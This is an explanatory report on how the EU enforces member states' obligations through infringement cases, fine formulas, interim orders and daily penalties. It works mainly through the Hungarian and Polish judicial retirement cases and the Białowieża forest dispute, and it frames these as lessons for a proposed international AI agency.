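# Enforcing member states' commitments in court: infringement cases, interim orders and daily fines, and what they imply for an international AI agency

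## How the European Union takes a member state to court

The 27 member states of the European Union (EU) have committed themselves by treaty to a common body of law. When one of them breaks that law, the EU's executive, the European Commission, can sue it before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Such a lawsuit is called an infringement case. If the government ignores the judgment, the court can fine it for each day of delay.

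Most infringement cases concern routine failures, such as a town without a sewage plant or a law that a parliament passed a year late. From 2012 the Commission also used the procedure against governments that were taking control of their national courts by appointing, removing or disciplining judges, which critics call judicial capture. In October 2021 the Court ordered one of these governments, Poland's, to pay one million euros a day. Few international courts have been able to impose such penalties on a state that openly refuses to carry out their rulings but remains a member of the organisation. The proposed international AI agency, which would monitor and enforce states' commitments on advanced AI, would also have to deal with such members.

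### From a letter to a judgment

The Commission sues under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It finds possible breaches through its own investigations or through complaints from citizens and businesses. The European Commission's *Stages of an infringement procedure* lays out the fixed sequence that follows. The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, which asks the government to explain itself, usually within two months. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can send a reasoned opinion, a formal request to comply that explains the legal grounds. The government usually has another two months to report what it has done. If it still does not comply, the Commission may refer the matter to the Court.

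EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) describes a typical batch of cases. On 19 November 2026 the Commission sent letters of formal notice to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over the EU's law against goods that cause deforestation. Each state had until 30 December 2023 to name the authorities that would enforce the law and to notify the Commission. Bulgaria had named authorities for every commodity except rubber. On the same day as it sent the letters, the Commission closed 55 other cases because the states concerned had resolved the problems.

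Few cases reach a judge. According to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), two thirds end after the first letter and around 95 percent end before the Commission refers them to court. The process is still slow. The cases that the Commission closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly a fifth had lasted more than five. The 95 percent figure is a poor guide to what happens when a government has decided to disobey, because most cases concern late paperwork, which a government has little reason to defend in court.

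If a case reaches judgment, the Court issues a declaratory ruling, which states whether the member state has broken EU law. The Court cannot strike down the national statute, force a ministry to act, or award damages to the people harmed. The state itself must take whatever measures the judgment requires.

Inside the country, the ruling gets much of its force from primacy, the rule that EU law prevails over conflicting national law, including national constitutions. National judges must not apply a statute that conflicts with EU law. This depends on judges being free to set such statutes aside, so a government that controls its judges can weaken the effect of many other EU rulings as well as those about judges.

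Governments can also sue each other under Article 259 TFEU, once they have put the complaint to the Commission and given it three months to state its view. They have done so only a handful of times, perhaps because a government may later need the vote of the one it sues. A government that wins such a case cannot then ask for a fine, since only the Commission can bring the later case seeking one.

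### The second case, for money

A state that loses an ordinary infringement case faces no immediate fine. If it fails to carry out the judgment, the Commission has to start a second procedure, under Article 260(2) TFEU. This one is shorter because the Commission sends a letter and gives the state a chance to reply, but does not issue a reasoned opinion. The Commission sent one such letter to Cyprus over untreated urban waste water, according to a Commission announcement carried by the news site IEU Monitoring. After the Court's ruling, 29 built-up areas still fell short of EU rules, and 16 were not expected to comply until 2029. The letter gave Cyprus two months to remedy the situation.

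If the Commission then returns to the Court, it must propose a fine, according to the European Commission's *Financial sanctions*. The Court can impose a lump sum, a daily penalty payment or both. The lump sum is a single fine for the time between the first judgment and the second, or between the first judgment and the day the state complied, if that came sooner. The daily penalty is meant to change what the government does next. It normally starts on the day of the second judgment and accumulates daily until the state complies, so the government saves money by complying sooner.

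The Commission routinely asks for both a lump sum and a daily penalty. If the state complies while the second case is pending, a daily penalty is no longer needed, but the Commission still seeks the lump sum, so a government cannot avoid paying by complying just before judgment. The money goes into the EU budget, and people harmed by the breach have to seek compensation in their national courts.

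Directives are EU laws that set a goal and leave each state to write it into national law by a deadline. If a state fails to notify the Commission that it has done this for a legislative directive, Article 260(3) TFEU allows the Commission to ask for a fine already at the first referral to the Court. The Court may not set the fine above the amount the Commission proposes.

### The formula for the proposed fine

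The Commission published its first method for calculating a daily penalty in 1997 and has revised it several times since. The current version comes from the European Commission's *Sankcje finansowe w postępowaniu w sprawie uchybienia zobowiązaniom państwa członkowskiego* (2023), the Polish text of its guidelines on financial sanctions:

**daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × n**

The flat rate is the same for every state. The European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) set it at 3,560 euros a day from March 2026.

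The Commission scores the seriousness of a breach from 1 to 20, based on the importance of the broken rule and the harm to the public and to individuals. It treats breaches of fundamental rights as especially serious. The score rises if the government will not cooperate and falls if there is a real obstacle to quick compliance, such as the need to plan, finance and build a treatment plant. The Commission's list of harms includes damage to the ability of national justice systems to help enforce EU law, which judicial capture causes.

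Duration is a multiplier between 1 and 3. It rises by 0.10 for each month between the first judgment and the Commission's decision to go back to Court, so it reaches its ceiling after two and a half years at the latest. Duration therefore raises the daily rate no more for a government that has held out for ten years than for one that has held out for three.

The last term, n, stands for the state's ability to pay. It is the state's gross domestic product (GDP) divided by the average GDP of the member states, so a state with average GDP has an n of 1.

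Suppose the Court finds that Poland has broken EU law, Poland does nothing, and three years later the Commission decides to return to the Court. The Commission rates the breach at 10, the middle of the scale. The duration factor is at its maximum of 3, and Poland's n for 2026 is 1.27. The Commission would propose 3,560 × 10 × 3 × 1.27 = 135,636 euros a day, or about 49.5 million euros a year.

For the lump sum, the Commission uses the same seriousness and n, lowers the flat rate to 1,190 euros, and multiplies by the number of days instead of the duration factor. If the second judgment came 1,460 days (four years) after the first, the sum would be 1,190 × 10 × 1.27 × 1,460, or about 22.1 million euros. If the result is below the state's minimum lump sum, which is 4,221,000 euros for Poland, the Commission proposes the minimum instead.

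The same breach costs other states very different amounts. The table applies the 2026 rates, with duration at its ceiling of 3.

| State | n | Daily penalty at seriousness 10 (euros) | Daily penalty at seriousness 20, the maximum (euros) | Minimum lump sum (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.49 | 693,132 | 1,386,264 | 21,570,000 |
| France | 4.38 | 467,784 | 935,568 | 14,557,000 |
| Poland | 1.27 | 135,636 | 271,272 | 4,221,000 |
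| Hungary | 0.31 | 33,108 | 66,216 | 1,030,000 |
| Malta | 0.03 | 3,204 | 6,408 | 100,000 |

Two Court judgments have led the Commission to change how it calculates the factor n. Until 2022, n reflected both a state's GDP and its institutional weight, measured most recently by its seats in the European Parliament. After the Court left out institutional weight in a case against Greece, the Commission replaced it with population, weighted at one third. In April 2024, in a case against Poland, the Court rejected population as well, because a country with many inhabitants does not necessarily have more money. The European Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions proposed by the Commission* (2025) therefore bases n on GDP alone. Poland's n fell from 1.37 in the 2023 list to 1.18 in the new one.

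The same document requires the penalty to be higher than the benefit that the state gains from the breach. An official can at least estimate that benefit when a government saves money by not building a sewage plant. It is much harder to see how anyone would put a price on control over judges, and a country's GDP does not indicate what that control is worth to its ruling party.

In a case under Article 260(2), the Court can set a lower or higher fine than the European Commission proposes, and the Commission acknowledged in April 2026 that the judges have set higher ones in recent years. In 2024 they ordered Hungary to pay a million euros a day in a dispute over asylum, about fifteen times the maximum the formula could produce for Hungary even at the 2026 rates. The Commission has since announced that it will calculate fines more strictly and propose larger ones.

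### Orders that apply before the judgment

Two lawsuits in a row take years, and a government can do a good deal of irreversible damage in that time. Article 279 TFEU therefore lets the Court issue an interim order, a binding order that applies until the final judgment. The Commission can ask for one only alongside a main case, and its request has to pass all three of these tests:

- **An arguable case.** The Commission's legal argument must look reasonable at first sight. It does not yet have to be right.
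- **Urgency.** Without the order, serious and irreparable damage would occur before the final judgment. Financial loss rarely qualifies, because the loser can pay it back later.
- **Balance of interests.** The harm that the order would prevent must outweigh the harm that it would cause if the state went on to win.

If a government were about to drain a protected marsh to build a road, the Commission would need a plausible argument that the nature directive forbids the work, and would have to show that the marsh would be gone by the time of the judgment. The Court would then weigh that loss against the harm of opening the road a couple of years late. If the project were a flood barrier and the rainy season were approaching, the balance might well favour letting the work go ahead.

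The Vice-President of the Court normally decides requests for interim orders, and in urgent cases can do so before the government has replied. An interim order does not decide the main case, but it binds the government immediately, and the Court can impose a daily fine if the government does not comply.

If a state does not pay a fine, the Commission can deduct the unpaid sum from money the EU owes the state, a step called offset. It does not need the government's consent, because the EU still holds the money.

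The EU's harshest political sanction is to suspend a state's votes under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. This is far harder to use than a court case, because every other member government must first agree that the state is in serious and persistent breach of the EU's values.

### The choice to sue

The Commission decides whether to start an infringement case. Article 258 allows it to go to Court but does not require it to. In 1989 the Court rejected an attempt by Star Fruit, a banana trader, to force the Commission to act against France, and held that private parties have no right to demand an infringement case. A citizen can complain to the Commission, but the Commission does not have to act on the complaint.

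The Commission has increasingly used its freedom not to bring cases. The political scientists Kelemen and Pavone counted the cases back to 1978 in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2022). The Commission opened 95 cases and referred 15 to the Court in 1978, and opened 1,952 and referred 259 in 2004. Between 2004 and 2018, new cases fell by 67 percent, to 643, and referrals fell by 87 percent, with only 34 in 2016. The EU nearly doubled its membership over the same years, so the Commission had far more governments to watch.

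In 2007 the Commission created EU Pilot, a structured exchange in which it tries to resolve problems with a government before sending any formal letter. By 2014 it was crediting EU Pilot with the fall in cases. It also said that it was concentrating on major breaches. Some scholars give a simpler explanation, that states had become more law-abiding.

Kelemen and Pavone find these explanations incomplete. Complaints to the Commission reached record levels after 2004, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that member states were complying better. Commission departments had to use EU Pilot from 2008 to 2016, but when it became optional, the number of new cases only partly recovered. If the Commission had dropped small cases to pursue big ones, the Court would probably have assigned its infringement cases to larger panels of judges, as it does with important matters. The panels did not grow,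 though their size is only a rough measure of a case's importance. The Commission's success rate also stayed at around 90 percent, so there is no sign that officials were picking the cases they were surest to win.

Kelemen and Pavone's own explanation is political. The Commission also proposes the EU's new laws, and it needs national governments to support them. They interviewed 24 people, 17 of them Commission insiders. More than half a dozen officials recalled that when José Manuel Barroso, who became the Commission's president in 2004, went to summits to win support for a policy, prime ministers would berate him about lawsuits he had never heard of. One official remembered him bringing a pilot's case on wheels, full of briefings on infringements, to prepare for these complaints. Barroso's office took control of the files and made dialogue the rule, against the wishes of nearly all the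 career staff. These recollections are anonymous, some concern events more than fifteen years old, and career officials who lost an internal fight may remember it unkindly. However, they explain the timing, unlike the rival accounts.

Not everyone accepts this diagnosis. Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, question whether the Commission has loosened its control, and whether its double role as lawmaker and enforcer is the system's main weakness. Condinanzi coordinated the Italian office that works to resolve infringement proceedings, and so knows the procedure from the defendant's side. Hofmann, another scholar of EU enforcement, points to a shift toward cases that begin in national courts. These have multiplied, while Court judgments in infringement cases are back at levels last seen in the 1980s, and Hofmann thinks the Commission has actively encouraged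 the change. Kelemen and Pavone reply that the two kinds of case rose together for decades before 2004, so one does not simply replace the other. Cases that begin in national courts also depend on national judges, so they are least useful where a government has captured those judges.

In 2025 the Commission opened 552 cases, fewer than in 2018, and closed 554, according to *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases* (Bonini, 2026), which reports on a hearing in the European Parliament. The Commission referred 71 cases to the Court, twice as many as in 2016 but only about a quarter of the 2004 total, and asked for fines in 20 of them. Of the new cases, 370 concerned directives that states had been late in writing into national law. The Commission opens such cases more or less automatically, so it made a real choice to act in only about 180, fewer than seven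 for each member state. It says that 76 percent of its early dialogues succeed, and it plans to hold more.

Kelemen and Pavone cite research that found the Commission very hesitant to bring broad cases even against governments that were dismantling the rule of law. The legal scholar Scheppele (2023), in *Treaties Without a Guardian*, calls its record over two decades of such problems "spotty at best". The Commission's wish to keep governments' support may explain only part of this reluctance. Gerda Falkner, whom Hofmann quotes, linked the decline in cases to growing doubt that a lawsuit can stop a breach when the government responsible wants it to continue.

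## Judges removed by lowering the retirement age: Hungary in 2012 and Poland in 2018

The cases of Hungary in 2012 and Poland in 2018 come close to a controlled test of what a lawsuit can do against a government that wants to continue its breach. Both governments removed senior judges by lowering the judges' retirement age, and the Commission sued both and won. In Hungary, few of the court leaders who had lost their posts got them back. In Poland, the judges returned to work right after the EU Court of Justice's first interim order, months before it ruled on the case.

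Lowering the retirement age lets a government replace many judges at once without having to give a reason for dismissing each one. It also looks like pension policy, and it removes the oldest judges, who are the most likely to hold senior posts.

### Hungary: a case about age

Until the end of 2011, Hungarian judges could stay in office to the age of 70. On 1 January 2012 a new constitution, the Basic Law, lowered the limit to the general pension age, which was then 62. Judges who had already reached 62 had to leave on 30 June, and those who reached it during 2012 had to leave on 31 December. The same dates applied to prosecutors, and the change was to extend to notaries in 2014. The president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, was exempt.

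The European Commission (2013) reported that around 274 judges and prosecutors in Hungary had to retire early. According to Scheppele, Kochenov and Grabowska-Moroz (2020), in *EU Values Are Law, after All*, the lower retirement age removed the most senior tenth of the judiciary and let the government replace many of the courts' leaders with judges it preferred.

The Commission acted quickly against Hungary. It sent its first letter on 17 January 2012, allowed one month instead of the usual two for a reply to the reasoned opinion, and brought the case to the Court on 7 June, three weeks before the first retirements. The Court used its expedited procedure and ruled five months later, on 6 November.

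The Commission argued that Hungary had discriminated against older workers, not that the government was attacking the independence of the courts. It relied on a 2000 directive on equal treatment in employment, under which the Court had already decided several disputes about compulsory retirement. It split its other concerns about Hungary's new institutions into separate cases, one on the central bank and one on the data protection supervisor, an approach that *Infringement actions 2.0* (2022) calls indirect, or piecemeal.

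*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber), 6 November 2012* (2012) treats the lower retirement age entirely as a matter of employment law. Hungary said it wanted a single retirement age across the public sector, where only judges, prosecutors and notaries had been free to work until 70, some of them drawing a salary and a pension together. It also wanted to open posts to younger lawyers. The Court accepted both aims as legitimate but rejected the means. Hungary had lowered the limit by eight years within months, while it was raising the general pension age by three years over eight years. The judges had no time to prepare for pensions at least 30 percent below their pay. The change would also fail to produce a balanced age structure, because eight age groups would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013, so lawyers who qualified slightly later would find few vacancies.

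Hungary's Constitutional Court had struck down part of the scheme in July 2012, with retroactive effect. The ruling gave the judges limited help because parallel rules in the constitution's transitional provisions stayed in force, as did the individual decisions that had ended each judge's service. A judge who wanted to return had to sue to annul that decision, and Hungary admitted at the hearing in Luxembourg that the outcome of such a suit was uncertain.

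### Why the victory changed so little

In March 2013 Hungary amended its law so that the retired judges could return. According to the government, 152 returned, 56 took a lump sum in compensation, one had reached 70 and one had died. Only 21 regained their senior administrative posts.

Scheppele and colleagues doubt these numbers. They add up to 210 judges, whereas the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, had estimated that the rule might affect as many as 270. They also fit badly with what the president of Budapest's Metropolitan Court said, which was that 14 of its 70 judges had to retire and only one had returned. That court may not be typical, but it was the most important general court in the country.

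The government could easily satisfy the judgment while keeping its appointees. It had filled the leading posts while the case was pending, so many judges who wanted to return could expect lower rank and pay. It also changed the pension rules. Judges who worked past the general retirement age had previously drawn a pension as well as a salary, but those who now returned could not. For a former court president of 65, a junior post without a pension was hardly better than staying retired with a pension and a lump sum. On 20 November 2013 the Commission declared itself satisfied and closed the case.

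This outcome followed from the Commission's complaint, which alleged age discrimination. Age discrimination harms the individual worker, and a state can remedy it by paying that worker. If the wrong is that a government has replaced the leadership of the courts, compensating the old leaders does not remedy it, because the people harmed are those who must now appear before the new ones. The Commission had not pleaded that wrong, so it had no ruling on it to enforce.

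The political scientists Blauberger and Kelemen compared the case to prosecuting the gangster Al Capone for tax evasion. Scheppele and colleagues replied that Capone at least went to prison, whereas Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, "got the judges he wanted".

A bolder complaint might not have succeeded in 2012. In its 2014 ruling on the data protection supervisor, the Court held that an official who fears early removal may comply in advance with what politicians want. Scheppele and colleagues think the Court could have applied the same reasoning to judges. But EU legislation expressly required data protection authorities to be independent. For judges, the Commission would have had to persuade the Court to derive such a duty from the treaties, without a precedent.

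### A pay dispute in Lisbon

The precedent came from Portugal, which temporarily cut the salaries of its public employees in 2014 while it was receiving financial assistance from the EU. The cuts applied to the judges of its Court of Auditors, among others. The judges' professional association sued, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice as case C-64/16. The association relied on a sentence in Article 19(1) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which obliges member states to "provide remedies sufficient to ensure effective legal protection" in the fields EU law covers (Pech 2018).

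The judges lost their case in February 2018, when the Court held that the cut did not harm their independence because it was temporary and applied to much of the public administration. But in the same judgment the Court interpreted Article 19(1) in a new way. A state must provide effective legal protection wherever EU law applies, and only an independent court can do so. Any national court that may have to rule on a question of EU law must therefore be independent, even if the law that threatens its independence has nothing to do with the EU.

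This reading freed the Commission from a restriction in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 47 of the Charter also guarantees an independent tribunal, but the Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, which a national statute on judges' retirement usually does not do. Under Article 19(1), the Commission need only show that the court in question can be asked to apply EU law, as practically every ordinary court can. Krajewski (2018), in *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses*, described the result as a rule-of-law clause that judges can enforce. Bonelli and Claes (2018), in *Judicial serendipity*, thought that the Portuguese judges might have accidentally found a way to protect the courts of Warsaw and Budapest.

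Scheppele and colleagues criticize the Commission more strongly. They point out that the treaty text had been there since the start of Hungary's turn and that scholars had argued for such a reading for a quarter of a century, yet the Commission waited until the Court had established it.

The Commission's first case about Poland's judges bears them out. A Polish law of July 2017 lowered the retirement age in the ordinary courts to 60 for women and 65 for men, and the Commission at first named sex discrimination as its key legal concern. It later added a complaint under Article 19(1) about the justice minister's power to decide which judges could stay on past the new age. The same law let the minister replace the presidents of ordinary courts at will for six months. The minister used this power widely, but the Commission did not challenge it, and the judgment it won in November 2019 did not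 affect the new presidents.

### The objection that courts are a national matter

When the Commission challenged Poland's lower retirement age for Supreme Court judges, the Polish government objected that the EU had no authority over the matter. The member states have never given the EU the power to organise their courts, and no EU law sets a retirement age for judges.

The Court agreed that the power was national, but held that a state must respect its EU obligations when it uses its own powers, including the obligation to keep its judiciary independent. The Court had long applied this reasoning to other national powers. For example, a state decides whether to extradite someone to a country outside the EU, but in doing so it must respect the rights that EU law gives to EU citizens.

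Poland, with Hungary's support, also argued that the Portuguese pay cut had come under EU law only because of the assistance programme. The Court answered that its reasoning on that point had not relied on the programme. Poland also pointed to other member states and to how governments choose the judges of the Court of Justice itself. The Court replied that defects elsewhere could not excuse a breach in Poland.

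The Warsaw law professors Bogdanowicz and Taborowski (2020), in *How to Save a Supreme Court in a Rule of Law Crisis*, defend the ruling as an ordinary use of old case law, in which the EU checks how Poland uses its power without taking that power over. That is a fair description of the legal technique. But the Court of Justice still decides where national power ends, and Article 19(1) now reaches practically every national court, so a government that dislikes the Court's decision has some reason to object that the Court was the one to make it.

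### Poland: 27 judges of the Supreme Court

The Polish law took effect on 3 April 2018. It lowered the retirement age at the Supreme Court from 70 to 65 and applied to judges already in office. Twenty-seven of them had to leave, nearly 40 percent of the court. They included the First President, although the constitution gave her a six-year term that ran until 30 April 2020. A judge who wanted to stay needed a certificate of good health and the consent of the president of Poland. The president did not have to give reasons for refusing, and no court could review the decision. The government also enlarged the Supreme Court. The National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges and was by then under political control, ran the selection for the new seats.

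The Commission opened its case on 2 July 2018 and went to Court on 2 October. This time it asked for an interim order as well as a fast judgment. It wanted Poland to suspend the new rules and let the judges keep the posts and rights they had before 3 April. It also wanted Poland not to replace them or appoint a new First President, and to report on what it had done. On 19 October, 17 days after the application, the Vice-President of the Court granted the request without waiting for Poland's reply. The Court confirmed the order on 17 December, finding that the law was likely to cause serious and irreparable damage to the EU legal order that no payment to the judges could undo.

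The First President summoned the retired judges, and they went back to work immediately after the October order. The government disagreed with the order, and Poles argued intensely over whether it should comply. Lawyers also disagreed about how to comply, because the order in effect revived a statute that the Polish parliament had repealed. Some thought that only a new statute could put the judges back in office. Bogdanowicz and Taborowski conclude that, in the Court's view, the order alone was enough. Parliament nevertheless passed a law on 21 November that removed the contested rules and reinstated the judges, and it came into force on 1 January 2019.

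Poland then told the Court that there was nothing left to decide. Hungary had argued the same about part of its case in 2012, after its Constitutional Court's ruling. The Court rejected both arguments because it judges a state by the situation when the deadline in the reasoned opinion expires, and disregards later changes. *Poland's Supreme Court reform breaches EU law, the bloc's top court rules* (Kosc, 2019) reported that the Commission still wanted a judgment, to establish the principle in EU law for every member state.

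On 24 June 2019, in case C-619/18, the Court held that judges must be able to stay in office until the mandatory retirement age or the end of a fixed term, and that a state may depart from this only for a compelling and legitimate reason and as far as necessary. Poland gave nearly the same reasons as Hungary had, saying it wanted to align the judges' retirement age with that of other workers and improve the age structure of the court. The Court had accepted such aims as legitimate in 2012, but in 2019, with judicial independence at the centre of the case, it examined whether they were the real ones. The drafters of the Polish law had explained it as a way to "de-communise" the Supreme Court, and the Court seriously doubted that the real aim was anything other than to push out a particular group of judges.

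The details of the law strengthened these doubts. Poland had lowered the limit by five years but allowed its president to extend a judge's service by up to six, so a judge whom the president favoured could stay until 71, a year longer than under the old law. The comparison with other workers also failed, because ordinary Poles may retire at 65, or 60 for women, but do not have to.

Simonelli (2019) observed in *Thickening up judicial independence* that the interim order had largely anticipated the result. The judgment was still the first in which the Court found a national rule incompatible with Article 19.

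The protection lasted for about a year and a half. In December 2019 parliament changed the rules for choosing the First President's successor. She served out her term, which ended in April 2020, and in May the president of Poland appointed Małgorzata Manowska, who had joined the Supreme Court on the nomination of the politically controlled National Council. Fifty of the court's judges signed a statement about irregularities in the procedure. Scheppele and colleagues regard the appointment as illegal and the Supreme Court as captured from then on.

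The Commission could have brought a broader case. Its first letter, in July 2018, had raised the National Council's lack of independence, but the Commission dropped the point before going to Court and never publicly explained why. The interim order therefore kept 27 judges in their posts but left the government free to change the rest of the court.

### Why Poland obeyed

| | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
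| New age limit takes effect | 1 January 2012 | 3 April 2018 |
| Commission's first letter | 17 January 2012 | 2 July 2018 |
| Commission goes to Court | 7 June 2012 | 2 October 2018 |
| Interim order | none | 19 October 2018 |
| Judgment | 6 November 2012 | 24 June 2019 |
| Days from first letter to judgment | 294 | 357 |

Bogdanowicz and Taborowski note that the expedited procedure cut the Polish case to less than half the usual length. The Hungarian judgment came faster, so speed alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries. In both countries the judges were already out of office when the Court of Justice issued its first binding ruling.

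The content of the ruling matters more. The Polish order restored the earlier position and barred the government from filling the vacancies, so the judges still had posts to return to. In Hungary the government appointed successors while the case was pending. The Commission went to Court 23 days before the first Hungarian retirements. If it had asked for an interim order that day and the Court had taken 17 days, as it later did for Poland, the order would have arrived six days before the retirements began.

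The Court might well have refused an interim order against Hungary, because the obvious harm in an age discrimination case is lost salary, which rarely meets the test of urgency. By choosing to argue age discrimination in 2012, the Commission therefore probably weakened its position during the case as well as after it.

The Polish judges also made the order easy to obey by returning to their offices. The government then had little left to do, and it would have had to publicly remove them a second time to defy the Court. It helped that the First President was one of these judges and could call the others back. Hungarian judges had to wait for parliament to change the law, or sue, and then choose between the government's offer of money and a lesser job.

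Scheppele and colleagues give some of the credit to the threat of fines. In November 2017 the Court had threatened Poland with a fine of at least 100,000 euros a day in a dispute over logging in the Białowieża forest, and they believe this threat still influenced the government a year later. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence of what Polish ministers were thinking.

Domestic politics also gave Poland's government reasons to retreat. Hungary's government had written its age limit into a new constitution, while Poland's relied on an ordinary statute that cut short a term of office fixed by the constitution, so the Polish judges had a strong legal case at home too. Poles voted in local elections two days after the order and would elect a new parliament within a year, which made an open break with the EU risky. Retreating meant giving up fairly little, because the First President's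 term would end in April 2020 anyway and the National Council was already selecting new judges.

Comparing the two cases cannot show which of these causes mattered, because most were present in Poland and absent in Hungary. The interim order seems to have been necessary to the outcome, since without it new appointees could have filled the vacancies. It is much less clear that the same order would have worked against a government with more to lose by obeying.

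### One large case instead of many small ones

Scheppele drew a different lesson from Hungary in *EU Commission v. Hungary* (2013), published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog two days after the Commission closed the case about the judges. The essay proposes a "systemic infringement action", in which the Commission would bundle related breaches into a single case. Each breach would be specific enough to stand alone, and the Commission would also claim that together they violate Article 2 TEU, which lists the EU's founding values, including democracy and the rule of law. Scheppele compares the Court to a doctor, who cannot treat a patient for "feeling bad" and needs to see the full set of symptoms before naming the disease.

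If the Court agreed, the state would have to correct the whole pattern rather than make a small fix to each law. If it refused, the EU would withhold part of the state's EU funds until it complied. Only the withholding would require new legislation, and no part of the plan would require a treaty change.

The longer version by Scheppele and colleagues applies this to the courts. The Commission would challenge the lower retirement age together with the new rules for appointing and disciplining judges and the rules that let officials move cases to friendlier courts. A government can find an innocent explanation for any one of these measures, but it is harder to explain why it adopted all of them.

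The Court already accepts a similar argument in waste cases. In 2005, after the Commission showed that Ireland had let 12 sites around the country operate in breach of an EU directive, the Court inferred that Ireland was generally failing to enforce the law. The Commission also won a case against Italy after documenting 4,866 illegal tips. It has lost several such cases for lack of proof, including one against Greece in which two examples were too few to establish a general practice.

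Scheppele and colleagues describe how separate cases can miss the connection between laws. One Hungarian law set new conditions for foreign universities and in effect singled out the Central European University in Budapest. Another required organisations with foreign donors to declare themselves foreign-funded, and a third put a 25 percent tax on donations to groups "supporting illegal migration". All three targeted organisations linked to the philanthropist George Soros, but the Commission treated them as unrelated problems. It won the university case in 2020, after the university had moved to Vienna.

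The proposal quickly drew objections. A bundle must still contain specific breaches, as a reply on Verfassungsblog (2013) pointed out, and EU law has very few rules on press freedom or free elections, where a government can do some of the worst damage. In the same debate, Matej Avbelj doubted that courts, least of all supranational ones, can protect values in practice. Paul Blokker warned that a purely legal approach might backfire. Jan Komárek liked the idea but was unsure whether the treaties, as most lawyers then understood them, allowed it.

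Other critics find words like "democracy" too vague for a court to apply. Scheppele and colleagues answer that judges can recognise an attack on the core of a principle without a definition that settles every marginal case. Their answer works well for judicial independence, on which the Court has developed detailed standards, but less well for values it has seldom had to define.

A case that combines several breaches takes time to assemble and prove, and Poland's Supreme Court judges kept their posts because the Commission brought a narrow case quickly. But that case protected the judges only for a time and did not save the court. The Commission could perhaps have combined speed with breadth by bringing a wider case and asking for an interim order on the most urgent breach. Even then, a government that will not carry out a narrow ruling has little reason to rebuild its institutions in response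 to a broad one, unless the EU can also withhold enough money.

Komárek's doubt is now much weaker. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Values of the European Union* (2026), found for the first time in an action against a member state that the state had infringed Article 2 itself. The case concerned a 2021 Hungarian law restricting minors' access to LGBTI content, and the European Parliament and 16 member states supported the Commission. An analysis published by SIEPS, the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, concludes that the Commission can now rely on Article 2 alone. *L'histoire sans fin des valeurs européennes* (2026) is more critical, and finds technical uncertainties in the new standard and a tension with the balance between the EU's constitutional order and those of its members.

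The ruling dealt with a single law, so it leaves open how much evidence the Commission would need to prove a pattern across many laws. It also came late, almost five years after the procedure began in July 2021 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Hungarian voters had just removed Orbán after 16 years in power when the Court ruled (Lobina and Martínez, 2026).

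## Two environmental disputes that brought in daily fines for ignoring interim orders

The EU treaties do not mention daily fines for ignoring interim orders. The Court of Justice announced that it had the power to impose them in November 2017, in a dispute about logging in Poland's Białowieża forest. So when the Court ordered Poland in October 2018 to let its Supreme Court judges return, the government knew that ignoring the order could cost it at least 100,000 euros a day. The Court first imposed such a fine in September 2021, in a dispute about the Turów coal mine. Five weeks later it relied on both orders when it fined Poland one million euros a day over the treatment of its judges.

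### Logging in the Białowieża forest

Białowieża, on Poland's border with Belarus, is one of the best-preserved natural forests in Europe. Some of its trees are centuries old, and rare beetles breed in its dead wood. The Commission put the forest on the EU's list of protected sites in 2007. After an outbreak of the spruce bark beetle, Poland's environment minister, Jan Szyszko, approved more logging in March 2016, including in areas where Poland had previously banned any intervention. Workers began to remove dead and infested trees across about 34,000 hectares, more than half of the protected site.

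The Commission sued on 20 July 2017 and asked for an interim order the same day. It argued that Poland had approved the work without first making sure it would not harm the site, as the EU's habitats directive requires. A week later, before Poland had replied, the Vice-President of the Court provisionally ordered a halt to the logging, with an exception for public safety.

Poland kept felling trees and relied on the exception. *Winter Is Coming*, a commentary on the case, says the government disregarded the order while claiming it had to cut down a large part of the forest to protect the public. According to the Reuters report *Poland faces 100,000 euros a day fine if it continues logging*, the people at risk included mushroom pickers, who might walk under weakened trees.

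The Commission checked this claim against satellite images, which showed felling in places where the Commission could see no danger to the public. It also compared photographs from Polish citizens with the forestry office's data on where the protected habitats were. On 13 September the Commission asked the Court to add a daily penalty payment. It suggested linking the amount to the loss of tree cover but did not name a figure.

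Poland asked for a hearing before the Grand Chamber, the large panel that decides the Court's most important cases, and got one. It also wanted the Commission to deposit 3.24 billion zloty as security for the damage a halt might cause. That was about 757 million euros, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately cease its active forest management operations* (2017). The Court refused because it saw no reason to doubt that the EU could pay damages if it lost.

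On 20 November 2017 the Grand Chamber confirmed the ban. Poland had argued that the beetles would do serious harm if foresters did not intervene, but it had not explained why a pause of a few months would matter so much. Felling old trees, however, would be irreversible regardless of how the case ended.

### How the Court derived the fine from Article 279

The Grand Chamber then turned to the penalty, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Poland* (2017) gives its reasoning in full. Poland had a serious objection. Article 260 TFEU expressly allows fines against member states, but only after the Court has found a breach and the state has failed to put it right. Article 279 provides only that the Court may prescribe "any necessary interim measures". Poland argued that the judges could not read a power to fine into those words just because it would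 be useful. It said that if the Commission thought Poland was ignoring the July order, the Commission should bring and win a new infringement case over that, then ask for a fine only if Poland still did not comply.

The Court reasoned that interim orders exist to ensure that the final judgment can still have its full effect. A judge who issues such an order must therefore be able to make it effective, and may add measures for that purpose even if nobody has asked for them. The prospect of a daily fine encourages a state to obey. The Court concluded that such a fine was itself an interim measure and that Article 279 already covered it.

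The Court refused to leave the payment to the Article 260 procedure because this would make interim orders much less likely to achieve their aim. In the forest case, two more lawsuits would have taken years, while the loggers needed only months to finish their work. The Court also said that the payment was not a punishment, since it was meant to secure obedience to an order still in force.

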